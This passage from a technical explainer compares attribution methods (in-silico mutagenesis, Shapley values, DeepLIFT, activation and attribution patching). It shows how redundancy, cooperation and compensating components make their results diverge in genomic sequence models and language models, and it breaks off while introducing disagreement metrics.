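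Removing two copies at a time doesn't solve the problem either if there are three. The output stays at 1 after any single or double removal, so a test of all pairs finds no interaction. Only removing all three shows that they matter. A similar problem occurs in language models when backup components take over from one that a researcher has disabled.

Letters within a motif often behave in the opposite way. Suppose a six-letter motif works only if all six letters are intact. Any single-letter mutation then reduces the output from 1 to 0, so an ISM map shows six letters of height 1, while each letter's Shapley share is 1/6. If the sequence contains a second, redundant copy of the motif, all twelve letters have height 0 on the ISM map, but each still has a Shapley share of 1/12.

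### Redundant sites and weak sites

Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019), in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, give redundancy as a reason not to rely on ISM. They trained a network to predict how strongly short DNA fragments activate a gene in a laboratory test. They point out that a fragment may have two adjacent motifs and need only one. Mutating either motif then leaves the fragment's activity unchanged, so ISM would miss both even if the model were perfectly accurate. They used DeepLIFT with shuffled references instead. The argument is sound, but the example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real sequences.

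Several copies of a motif aren't always redundant, though. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, studied a network that predicts how strongly the protein RBFOX1, whose motif is UGCAUG, binds to short pieces of RNA. They plotted ISM maps for two sequences with high predictions, one of which had a perfect match to the motif. The best matches in the other sequence each had two wrong letters, but there were several of them, and ISM highlighted them.

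This suggested that the weak sites add up, but a map of one sequence can't separate their effects from those of the surrounding letters. Koo and colleagues therefore inserted motifs into 1,000 synthetic sequences and averaged the change in the prediction:

(1/N) × the sum over N backgrounds of [f − f].

Global importance analysis estimates the effect of inserting a motif by averaging across background sequences, so that chance features of any one background matter less. Researchers used it to test one, two and then three copies at fixed positions, first of UGCAUG and then of AGAAUG, which has two wrong letters. For each motif, every additional copy added about the same amount to the effect. Copies placed too close together had a smaller joint effect, probably because bound proteins would get in each other's way.

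The sites are therefore close to additive, with I near zero, and ISM should give each of them about the right score. The network had learned similar behaviour for most of the 244 binding experiments in the study. Its output was a log-transformed binding score, so the effects are additive on the log scale.

### The GATA1 and TAL1 simulation

Redundancy and cooperation can also occur in the same sequence. In the DNA simulation by Shrikumar and colleagues, one task was to predict whether a sequence contained both GATA1 and TAL1 motifs. One motif of each kind was enough, but a sequence could contain up to three copies of either. The sequences were divided equally among those with both kinds, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. The network had two convolutional layers, a layer that averaged their output over the whole sequence, and one fully connected layer.

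The researchers had built the sequences themselves, so they could say in advance what a good map should show. A TAL1 motif should score high when the task is to detect TAL1 and low when the task is to detect GATA1. When the task is to detect both together, both motifs should score high, and higher in sequences with both than in sequences with only one. This last comparison tests whether a method reveals cooperation.

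On the question about both motifs, as described earlier, several methods missed some strong TAL1 matches, while DeepLIFT with RevealCancel missed none.

Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, also missed no motifs when multiplied by the input, so by that measure it did as well as RevealCancel. But it gave TAL1 positive scores for the question about GATA1, and its scores for the question about both motifs were no higher in sequences that had both.

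The RevealCancel scores fell into tiers, and Shrikumar and colleagues traced these to the number of copies. When a sequence has several TAL1 motifs, they share the credit for TAL1 being present. Shapley values show the pattern in an idealised model that outputs 1 if the sequence has GATA1 and at least one TAL1:

| Motifs in the sequence | Share of GATA1 | Share of each TAL1 | Removal effect of GATA1 | Removal effect of each TAL1 |
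|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GATA1, one TAL1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| One GATA1, two TAL1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| One GATA1, three TAL1 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1 | 0 |

With two TAL1 copies, GATA1 completes the requirement in two thirds of the orders, since it does so whenever it doesn't come first. The TAL1 copies split the remaining third, so their combined share is lower than the half that a single copy would get, although the model still needs TAL1 as much as it needs GATA1. A low score for a TAL1 motif might mean that the motif is a poor match, or that the sequence contains another good one.

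### Double mutants

The most direct way to find an interaction is to change two features separately and then together. With Δ for each change in output relative to the original sequence,

I = Δ(both) − Δ(feature 1) − Δ(feature 2).

This gives the same I as before because it combines the same four outputs. The sign of I reverses if one records losses instead of changes, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. The work required rises steeply with the number of positions. A 200-letter sequence has 600 single-letter variants but 179,100 double-letter variants.

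An interaction may also reflect a general property of the model's output rather than something special about the pair. *Evolutionary Constraints Improve Protein Large Language Model Predictions for Protein Stability* describes a protein model in which two mutations together nearly always have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, so almost every pair would look redundant if compared with zero interaction. The study therefore used control pairs at similar distances in the protein p53 as the baseline for each pair of interest. Pairs with a previously validated interaction exceeded their controls in 10 of 12 cases.

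Laboratory measurements of double mutants also show how well models have learned real interactions. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) tested DNA models on the splicing of RNA from 110 genes. Predictions from Nucleotide Transformer v3 had a rank correlation of 0.409 with the measured effects of single mutations and 0.500 with those of double mutations, but only 0.046 with the interaction between the two mutations. For double mutations, simply adding the two predicted single effects gave a correlation almost as high, at 0.493.

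Part of the low figure comes from noise, since repeated measurements of the interaction correlated at only 0.171. A second dataset covers the same mutations on two versions of a regulatory element that differ at one letter. AlphaGenome reached 0.260 for the interaction in this dataset and predicted best for letters within 10 positions of each other. Measurements in another cell type reached 0.421, so the models missed interactions that experiments can detect.

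A difference between a removal map and a Shapley map can therefore show that positions interact in the model without being good evidence that they interact in the cell. Agreement between the maps can also mislead, because the model may have learned simple additive effects for motifs that cooperate in the cell.

### Removing motifs and longer stretches

Ablating a whole motif at once avoids adding up the effects of its individual letters. When letters cooperate, changing any one of them may already remove the motif's whole effect, so the sum can count the same loss more than once. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, ablated motifs in a ChromBPNet model of DNA accessibility in fetal heart cells. They sampled 1,000 examples of each motif and replaced every letter with the one whose estimated DeepLIFT contribution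 was closest to zero. Ablating motifs with positive contributions lowered the predicted accessibility, and ablating those with negative contributions raised it slightly. The test is a useful check on DeepLIFT but isn't fully independent of it, because the replacement letters were also chosen using DeepLIFT.

Ablation needs a control for the effect of the replacement itself. *MEDNA-DFM* (2026), a study of a model that predicts chemical marks on DNA, replaced the fruit-fly motif GAGG with CTCC and runs of AAAA with TATA, which kept the share of G and C the same. Accuracy on negative examples stayed at 0.9299, which the paper takes as evidence that the replacements didn't disturb the background. But the negative examples weren't altered, so the model's accuracy on them couldn't have changed. Making the same kind of replacement elsewhere in the sequences would have been a better test.

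Ablating one motif can still miss redundancy, since the other copy remains. *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics* (Toneyan and Koo, 2023) looked for larger groups in the long DNA inputs of Enformer, a model of gene expression. Toneyan and Koo divided each input into tiles of 5,000 letters, then shuffled each tile in turn to find the one that lowered a gene's predicted activity the most. They kept that tile shuffled while they searched for the next, and repeated the process. They then compared the total drop in predicted activity with the sum of the drops from shuffling each tile alone.

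The two curves were similar on average, but the 152 sequences whose surroundings raised the gene's activity differed widely. Toneyan and Koo classified 65 as additive, 59 as redundant and 28 as cooperative, so the similar averages do not show that the tiles mostly act additively. In the cooperative group, subtracting the separate losses gave a predicted activity below zero, which is impossible. The identity explains this, because under cooperation the removal effects add up to more than the activity there is to lose.

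They also tested single tiles by placing each one with the start of the gene in an otherwise shuffled sequence. Tiles that raised activity in the original sequence often had only small effects in the shuffled one, so a tile could be necessary in the original without being sufficient on its own. As they inserted more such tiles, the predicted activity levelled off. This is joint saturation on a much larger scale than two neighbouring motifs, and a likely source of the redundancy. However, shuffling many tiles makes the input very different from natural DNA, so the later steps of such a search are less reliable than the first.

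### Inserting motifs into neutral backgrounds

Inserting motifs one at a time into an empty background reveals redundant motifs that removal misses, since either copy raises the output on its own. But it misses motifs that cooperate. In the model a × b, inserting either motif alone does not change the output, so finding the cooperation requires inserting both together.

Liu and colleagues did this systematically for 138 pairs of motifs that tended to occur as a unit. They used 100 inaccessible stretches of the genome as backgrounds and ran the model with neither motif, with each alone and with both. They tried every orientation and every distance from 0 to 200 letters, and averaged the results over five trained copies of the model. They measured effects on the natural logarithm of the predicted count of accessible DNA fragments, and defined synergy as the joint effect minus the sum of the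 separate effects, which is I.

They called a pair synergistic if its value of I was above 0.15 at its best arrangement and it passed a statistical test. On the original count scale, the pair's combined effect had to exceed the product of its separate effects by at least 16 percent. Of the 138 pairs, 67 qualified. The researchers left another 18 unclassified because DeepLIFT attributed the effect to letters other than the inserted ones. That check catches cases where an insertion accidentally creates a new motif at its edge.

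The effect depended strongly on an exact arrangement in 48 pairs and persisted at distances between 20 and 150 letters in 27. Some pairs showed both patterns. One of the 48 needed a gap of five letters, the same gap that earlier laboratory work had found between the two proteins that bind it. This independent result makes the example more convincing than a high score alone would.

The count of 67 may be somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues chose the arrangement with the largest joint effect out of several hundred and then tested for synergy on the same backgrounds, which favours results that are high by chance. But when they tested the pairs in all 189 cell types, only 8.9 percent of the results were synergistic, so the procedure doesn't find synergy everywhere. They tested only for positive interactions, so a pair that failed the test could be additive or redundant.

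The effect of some motifs changes sign depending on which other sites are present. *Transcription factor interactions explain the context-dependent activity of CRX binding sites* (2024) examined artificial regulatory elements for light-sensing cells in the eye. Each site for the factor CRX raised activity on its own, but the sites interacted negatively with each other, so elements with many of them acted as silencers. The model accounted for measurement saturation separately, which makes it less likely that the negative interaction was only a ceiling effect in the assay.

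For example, suppose each site adds 1 to the output and each pair of sites subtracts 1. Four sites then give 4 − 6 = −2, and three give 3 − 3 = 0. Inserting one site into an empty background raises the output by 1, so its insertion effect is +1. Removing one of the four raises the output by 2, so its removal effect is −2. Its Shapley share is −0.5, a quarter of the four-site total. Whether a site acts as an activator or a silencer therefore depends on what else is in the sequence.

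Even a single motif can interact with an apparently neutral background. Koo and colleagues inserted the motif of another RNA-binding protein, VTS1, into synthetic RNA designed to fold into a hairpin. Their model predicted stronger binding when the motif was in the loop than when it was in the stem. Averaging over random backgrounds would have mixed the two cases. Programs such as *inMOTIFin* make it easier to generate backgrounds with chosen properties, but the user still has to know which properties matter.

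### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

Testing every pair is expensive, so Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, combined mutation with attribution. Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, computes an importance map, mutates one feature (the source), computes the map again and records how every other feature (the target) has changed:

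interaction score = importance of the target before the mutation − importance of the target after it.

Two positions cooperate if mutating one (the source) makes the other (the target) less important, and they are redundant if it makes the target more important. One backward pass per mutation scores all targets at once. For a 200-letter sequence, covering every single-letter mutation takes 601 passes, including one for the original sequence, whereas testing every pair of mutations directly would mean scoring 179,100 double mutants.

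The score depends on the attribution method used. If the method measures removal effects, feature 2's attribution changes from m₂ + I to m₂ when feature 1 is removed, so the score is I. If the method gives Shapley shares, the attribution changes from m₂ + I/2 to m₂, so the score is I/2. The two versions would rank pairs in the same order here, but their sizes aren't comparable.

Plain gradients can miss the interaction entirely. In min(1, 2a + 2b), each feature alone raises the sum to 2, which is above the cap of 1. The gradient for b is therefore zero with or without a, and so is the interaction score. DeepLIFT reveals the redundancy because it gives b a score of 0.5 when a is present and 1 when a is absent. Greenside and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses of the underlying attribution method carry over to the interaction scores, and they recommend using more than one method.

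The researchers first tried the method on simulated DNA. Positive sequences contained motifs for both ELF1 and SIX5, negative sequences contained motifs for only one of the two, and motifs for two other factors appeared at random as distractors. The trained network classified new sequences perfectly. Only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 motifs had high interaction scores, whether the researchers used DeepLIFT or gradients. The method clearly succeeded on this test, though the problem was easy and had little noise.

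They then applied it to a network trained on real binding data for GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1. When they replaced a GATA1 motif with average letter frequencies, the importance of nearby TAL1 motifs often dropped. The interaction scores were significantly higher for motifs within 20 letters of each other than for more distant pairs, although some strong interactions reached about 70 letters. Earlier experiments had found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away, so the model's longer interactions are at least plausible.

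### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact can depend on whether the output is measured in counts or in logarithms. Suppose a region's accessibility is 100 with neither of two motifs and 200 with either one alone.

| Accessibility with both motifs | I in counts | I in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 350 | +50 | −0.13 |
| 400 | +100 | 0 |

With an accessibility of 350, the two motifs cooperate when measured in counts and are redundant when measured in logarithms. Both descriptions are correct, because cooperation is judged here against a model in which the motifs' effects add, and redundancy against one in which they multiply.

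Zhou, Guruvayurappan and colleagues (2024) analysed experiments that disrupted pairs of enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene. They found that the enhancers' effects multiply, without additional synergy. Nearly every active pair would therefore appear cooperative on a linear scale but show no interaction on a log scale. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* found something similar in Enformer, where the product of promoter, enhancer and background strengths accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the model's predictions.

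Estimates of how common cooperation is are hard to compare. In *ETNet*, a model of which enhancers interact with each other, 76.7 percent of pairs had more than additive importance scores, whereas Toneyan and Koo classified 28 of 152 sequences as cooperative in Enformer. Some of that gap could come from what ETNet predicts. Predicting whether two enhancers interact requires looking at both, so a model trained for that task would probably show cooperation even if the enhancers' effects on a gene were independent.

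### Explanation or convention

The two features play identical roles in min(1, a + b) and in a × b, so any method that treats them alike and satisfies completeness must divide the interaction equally between them. The only real choice was to require completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the total.

Unequal features can reasonably share the total in more than one way. For the binding sites with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, dividing the total of 0.95 in proportion to the insertion effects gives 0.61 and 0.34, whereas the Shapley shares are 0.675 and 0.275. Both rules treat equal features alike and give the right total, but the proportional rule is undefined for a × b, where both insertion effects are zero. Shapley values follow from the further requirement that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their scores. This is convenient for analysing models that add up many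 parts, but it doesn't show that the Shapley shares describe the binding sites more accurately.

The best argument for equal shares is that they give redundant motifs a nonzero score, so someone searching a sequence for motifs is less likely to overlook them. Each share is also an average of real changes in the model's output, which one could check by running the model. But the average can differ from every one of those changes. In min(1, a + b), for example, adding a feature changes the output by 1 or 0, while the map shows 0.5. The share also depends on what counts as one feature, as the extra copies of TAL1 showed.

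Equal shares are a reasonable way to divide credit, but they poorly predict what happens when a feature is lost. Predicting that requires m₁, m₂ and I, which take only four runs of the model with a single reference. The number of combinations doubles with each additional feature, so the full calculation is impractical for the individual letters of a long sequence. For ten motifs, though, it takes 1,024 runs, fewer than an ordinary ISM map of 400 letters requires.

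## Disagreement between methods in language models

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An importance map of its input gives a score to each token, or to each passage if the text is long. The same three quantities apply here as for DNA. The main practical difference is that the model represents each token by an embedding, a list of learned numbers. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, whereas a DNA letter needs only four.

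### Two phrases with the same information

A model should continue the text "At the Eiffel Tower, in the French capital, Ann said she loved" with "Paris". Either "the Eiffel Tower" or "the French capital" is enough to identify the city.

The gradient for a token contains one number for every number in its embedding, so a method has to condense them into a single score. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the matching embedding value and adds up the products. Leaving out a phrase is simpler. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for a unit i of the context, which can be a word, a phrase or a passage:

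s(i) = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without i).

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion, which masks or replaces tokens instead of deleting them. Integrated gradients moves all the embeddings in a straight line from a reference, such as the embedding of a padding token, to their actual values. The points in between generally don't correspond to any token, just as mixtures of letters don't correspond to any DNA sequence.

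To do the calculation by hand, we can treat each phrase as one feature that is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Suppose the only possible continuations are "Paris" and "London". The logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "London" is −4 without either phrase, and each phrase adds 8. The probability of "Paris" is then 0.02 with neither phrase, 0.98 with one and 0.999994 with both. The two phrases play identical roles, so each gets the same score:

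| Output | Gradient times input | Leaving the phrase out | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Paris" | 0.00005 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| Logit difference | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Language models' outputs are more commonly measured as log-probabilities, and on that scale the three methods differ by factors of hundreds or more. Leaving out one phrase lowers the log-probability by 0.018, while leaving out both lowers it by 4.0. This model is additive on the logit scale, so the methods agree there. A real model might instead identify the city from the first phrase and then not use the second, in which case leaving out either phrase would barely change the logits.

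### Text classifiers in 2021

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) measured how well attribution methods agreed on the text classifiers of the time. The researchers trained a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two of the five tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the other three involved pairs of sentences or questions. For 500 test examples from each task, they ranked all the tokens by integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two approximations to SHAP, and LIME, which masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

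They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean tau was 0.27, so a typical pair of methods put about 63 percent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Agreement was much higher on the BiLSTM (0.43) than on DistilBERT (0.11). On short film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 on the BiLSTM but 0.05 on DistilBERT. DeepLIFT's poor handling of multiplied activations can't explain that gap on its own, because a BiLSTM's gates also multiply activations.

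All five methods measure something close to a contribution against a reference, and none of them is a plain gradient or the removal of one token at a time. They still disagreed badly on the transformer. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the ranking includes every token and the order of tokens that hardly matter is mostly noise. Neely and colleagues argue that several different rankings can be equally faithful to a model, so low agreement doesn't show that any of the methods is bad.

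### Tokens and passages in large language models

Newer studies tend to compare methods by how well they predict the effect of masking. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took 60 cases in which a large language model had produced a wrong token, and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model's first choice changed. Plain gradients required masking 3.7 tokens on average and failed in two cases. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded in every case, one with an average of only 1.7 tokens. Masking is a large change, which puts plain gradients at a disadvantage.

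How well integrated gradients performs depends on the test. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that integrated gradients often scored low, and sometimes below zero, when the researchers perturbed the input to check whether high-scoring tokens were sufficient for the output. *GrAInS* found it more reliable than plain gradients for choosing which tokens should guide steering. Each comparison favoured the approach its paper introduced, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

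Redundancy is a practical problem for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, because a search often returns the same fact several times. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), for half of the questions whose answer also appeared on another page, the top five search results included both the official source page and a copy. When the researchers masked the official source, the system could still find the answer in the copy. The measured effect of redundancy was above 22 points in every comparison, while masking random lines covering the same area changed the results by 3.7 to 10.1 percent. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes a similar failure when leaving out one passage at a time, and uses Shapley values instead.

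A passage can have a leave-one-out score near zero because the model already knew its content or because the context repeats it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* uses these scores to label a passage as mostly known from training if it has less than an equal share of the total positive effect. But suppose a context contains two copies of a fact that the model has never seen. Removing either copy changes little, so both could be labeled "already known" even though the model needs one of them.

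Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated text should get a low score, since repetition shouldn't make a claim look better supported. Their score measures how much information a passage adds about the output, given the rest of the context. In their example, someone gets directions from three people, two of whom say to turn left. They argue that a good explanation would credit the first of those two. By their own proof, however, exact duplicates both score zero, so neither person would get credit. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged, which can't be true when the added text duplicates one of them. The score is useful for finding passages that add information the others don't, but it doesn't identify where the answer came from.

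The model's memory can hold another copy of a fact in the retrieved passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. An answer with the false fact must have come from the passages, and an answer with the original fact from memory. In five sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Llama-3.1-8B, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the testable claims came from memory.

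Abbas and colleagues then used these labels to test how well ten attribution methods separated the two kinds of claim. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random pair of claims, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context averaged 0.79 at the disputed token itself, but gave about 0.7 over the whole sentence, probably because most words in a sentence don't depend on the disputed fact.

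### Patching internal components

To learn how a model computes its answer, researchers ask the same questions about its internal components. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. These components add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total at each position, and the model computes its logits from the final total.

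Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". One runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second prompt but replaces one value with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. For a component n, an original input x, another input x′ and an output measure L,

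effect(n) = L(x, with n set to its value on x′) − L(x).

Activation patching measures a counterfactual effect, and the altered prompt x′ serves much like a reference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, whereas an Italian version of the prompt would find components that track the language. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the output measure and the way of corrupting the prompt can also change the results considerably.

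Each component needs its own run, which becomes impractical for small components. Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron values on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimate(n) = (value of n on x′ − value of n on x) · ∂L/∂n, taken at x.

This is the same first-order approximation that TISM uses for mutations, applied inside the network.

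### Components that the gradient misses

In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) traced many of attribution patching's missed components to two causes, one of which is saturated attention. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and a softmax turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the softmax behaves like a sigmoid of that key's score.

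Suppose a token's score is 6 above the combined level of the others, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. Patching its key lowers the score by 8, which reduces the weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02 because the sigmoid is almost flat at the starting point.

The paper corrects the estimate for queries and keys by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the estimate would start from the true drop of 0.88. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

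The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11 percent, it gives a total of 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true value, and the component appears to have almost no effect.

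Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing the estimate each time, and averaging the absolute values. If the whole indirect effect in the example runs through one layer of a 36-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and the final average is about 0.3. This is well below the true effect of 1 but 30 times the original estimate, which may be enough for the component to be selected for activation patching. They recommend using attribution patching to select candidates in this way, and they evaluated the ranking of components rather than the estimated sizes of the effects.

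In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching already found the important components with less computation than the other approximations tested. Recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the further improvement for attention components. Blocking layers helped identify some neurons with large effects that the gradient had ranked far too low. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which fits the explanation that indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden its total effect, perhaps indirect paths that cancelled each other. Blocking layers helped less in averages over many prompts, because the cancellations differed from prompt to prompt.

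### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In simple ReLU networks the two would be the same, as we saw earlier. But transformers also contain smooth activation functions and normalisation steps, and relevance propagation has separate rules for these.

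Before a layer reads the residual stream, LayerNorm divides the values by a measure of their overall size. The original and patched values often have similar sizes even when their content differs, so the divisor may be nearly the same for both. Relevance patching's rule for normalisation treats the divisor as a constant, while the ordinary gradient extrapolates from how it changes near the original values.

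The test used 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. In the second sentence of each pair, the two names swap roles. The table gives each approximation's correlation with real activation patching. The value for attribution patching is before the slash, and the value for relevance patching is after it.

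| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Attribution patching's estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, so they gave essentially no information about those outputs. Across eight models, relevance patching was more accurate in every comparison except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. But it was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B than on the other models, with a best correlation of 0.62, so it is worth checking a sample of components by real patching when working with a newer model.

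These poor results for attribution patching don't contradict the good ones on Pythia. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the outputs of whole layers, while Kramár and colleagues patched individual neurons and parts of attention heads. Attribution patching relies on a linear approximation, which is usually more accurate for small changes than for large ones. The 2025 comparison also left out the two corrections from 2024, which had been tested only on Pythia models.

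### Components that take over

Real activation patching avoids these approximation errors, but it can still give an important component a low score. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They measured the correct name's logit minus the other name's, which averaged 3.56. Three attention heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, appeared to copy the correct name to the output.

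Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. The researchers named the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the knockout, some had behaved much like Name Mover Heads, while others had copied both names or the wrong one. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spare capacity.

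*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require dropout. The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else fixed. It resembles a contribution because, if the final normalisation is held fixed, the direct effects of all the components add up to the logit, apart from constant terms. The total effect is the change in the logit after replacing the layer's output and letting all later layers respond.

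For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also break the layers that use its output. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Part of this came from other attention layers that increased their output. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token and did so less after the removal. This second kind of compensation doesn't require a backup component. If a layer adds 2 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 1, removing the layer also removes the subtraction, so the total effect is only 1.

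Even the normalisation step can compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Take a head in the last layer that adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and suppose that its removal increases the scale by 2 percent. The change in the logit is

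0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21.

The head appears less than half as important as its direct effect suggests, although no other component has reacted to its loss. By one estimate, this mechanism might account for about 30 percent of the repair of direct effects.

Rushing and Nanda also extended the evidence from whole layers and special prompts to single heads on general text, in several model families and sizes. Compensation was common in later layers but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Scaling up every score in an activation-patching map by a fixed percentage would therefore be the wrong correction.

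The closest evidence from newer models comes from ordinary runs, with nothing removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. This is related to the MLP behaviour in Chinchilla and suggests that direct and total effects could differ in these models too. But it isn't a replication of the backup-head finding, and the pattern was absent from GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues discovered those heads.

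### Corrupting and restoring

Activation patching also gives different answers depending on its direction. Corrupting, or noising, starts from a normal run and inserts a value from a corrupted one, which tests whether a component is necessary. Restoring, or denoising, starts from a corrupted run and inserts a normal value, which tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. Let the output be 1 when the model gives the right answer and 0 when it doesn't:

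| Structure | Output when one corrupts only A | Output when one restores only A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| A OR B | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Corrupting one component at a time finds both A and B under AND but neither under OR, and restoring one at a time does the opposite. The two tests measure the removal and insertion effects from the previous section, which differ by the interaction. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests for input tokens, checking an importance map once by blanking out the highest-scoring tokens and once by blanking out all the others.

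Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a main head and its backup as an OR structure, so restoring should reveal heads that corrupting misses. But restoring can miss components in longer chains. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", while restoring the head or either word alone does nothing. The neuron's normal value already contains the result of the earlier steps, so restoring it makes the neuron look sufficient and hides the components it depends on, whereas corrupting finds all of them.

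A real network mixes both structures, so even a careful search can miss components. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together account for most of the model's performance on the Mary and John task. To test whether the set was complete, they knocked out the same heads from the set and from the full model. If it were complete, the two should still perform about equally well. They did when the researchers knocked out random heads or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found combinations that made the two logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, most of the full model's original 3.56.

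## How much the methods disagree in practice

Calculations on small models show how much importance maps can differ. To learn how much they usually differ on trained models, researchers compute many maps and compare them in pairs. The result depends a good deal on the measure of agreement, because two maps can share their highest-scoring positions and still rank the remaining positions in unrelated orders.

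### What users count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the first large measurement of this disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one of the data scientists thought that raw scores from different methods can't be compared, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

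The researchers turned these habits into six metrics. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign when choosing them. The simplest is feature agreement, or top-k overlap:

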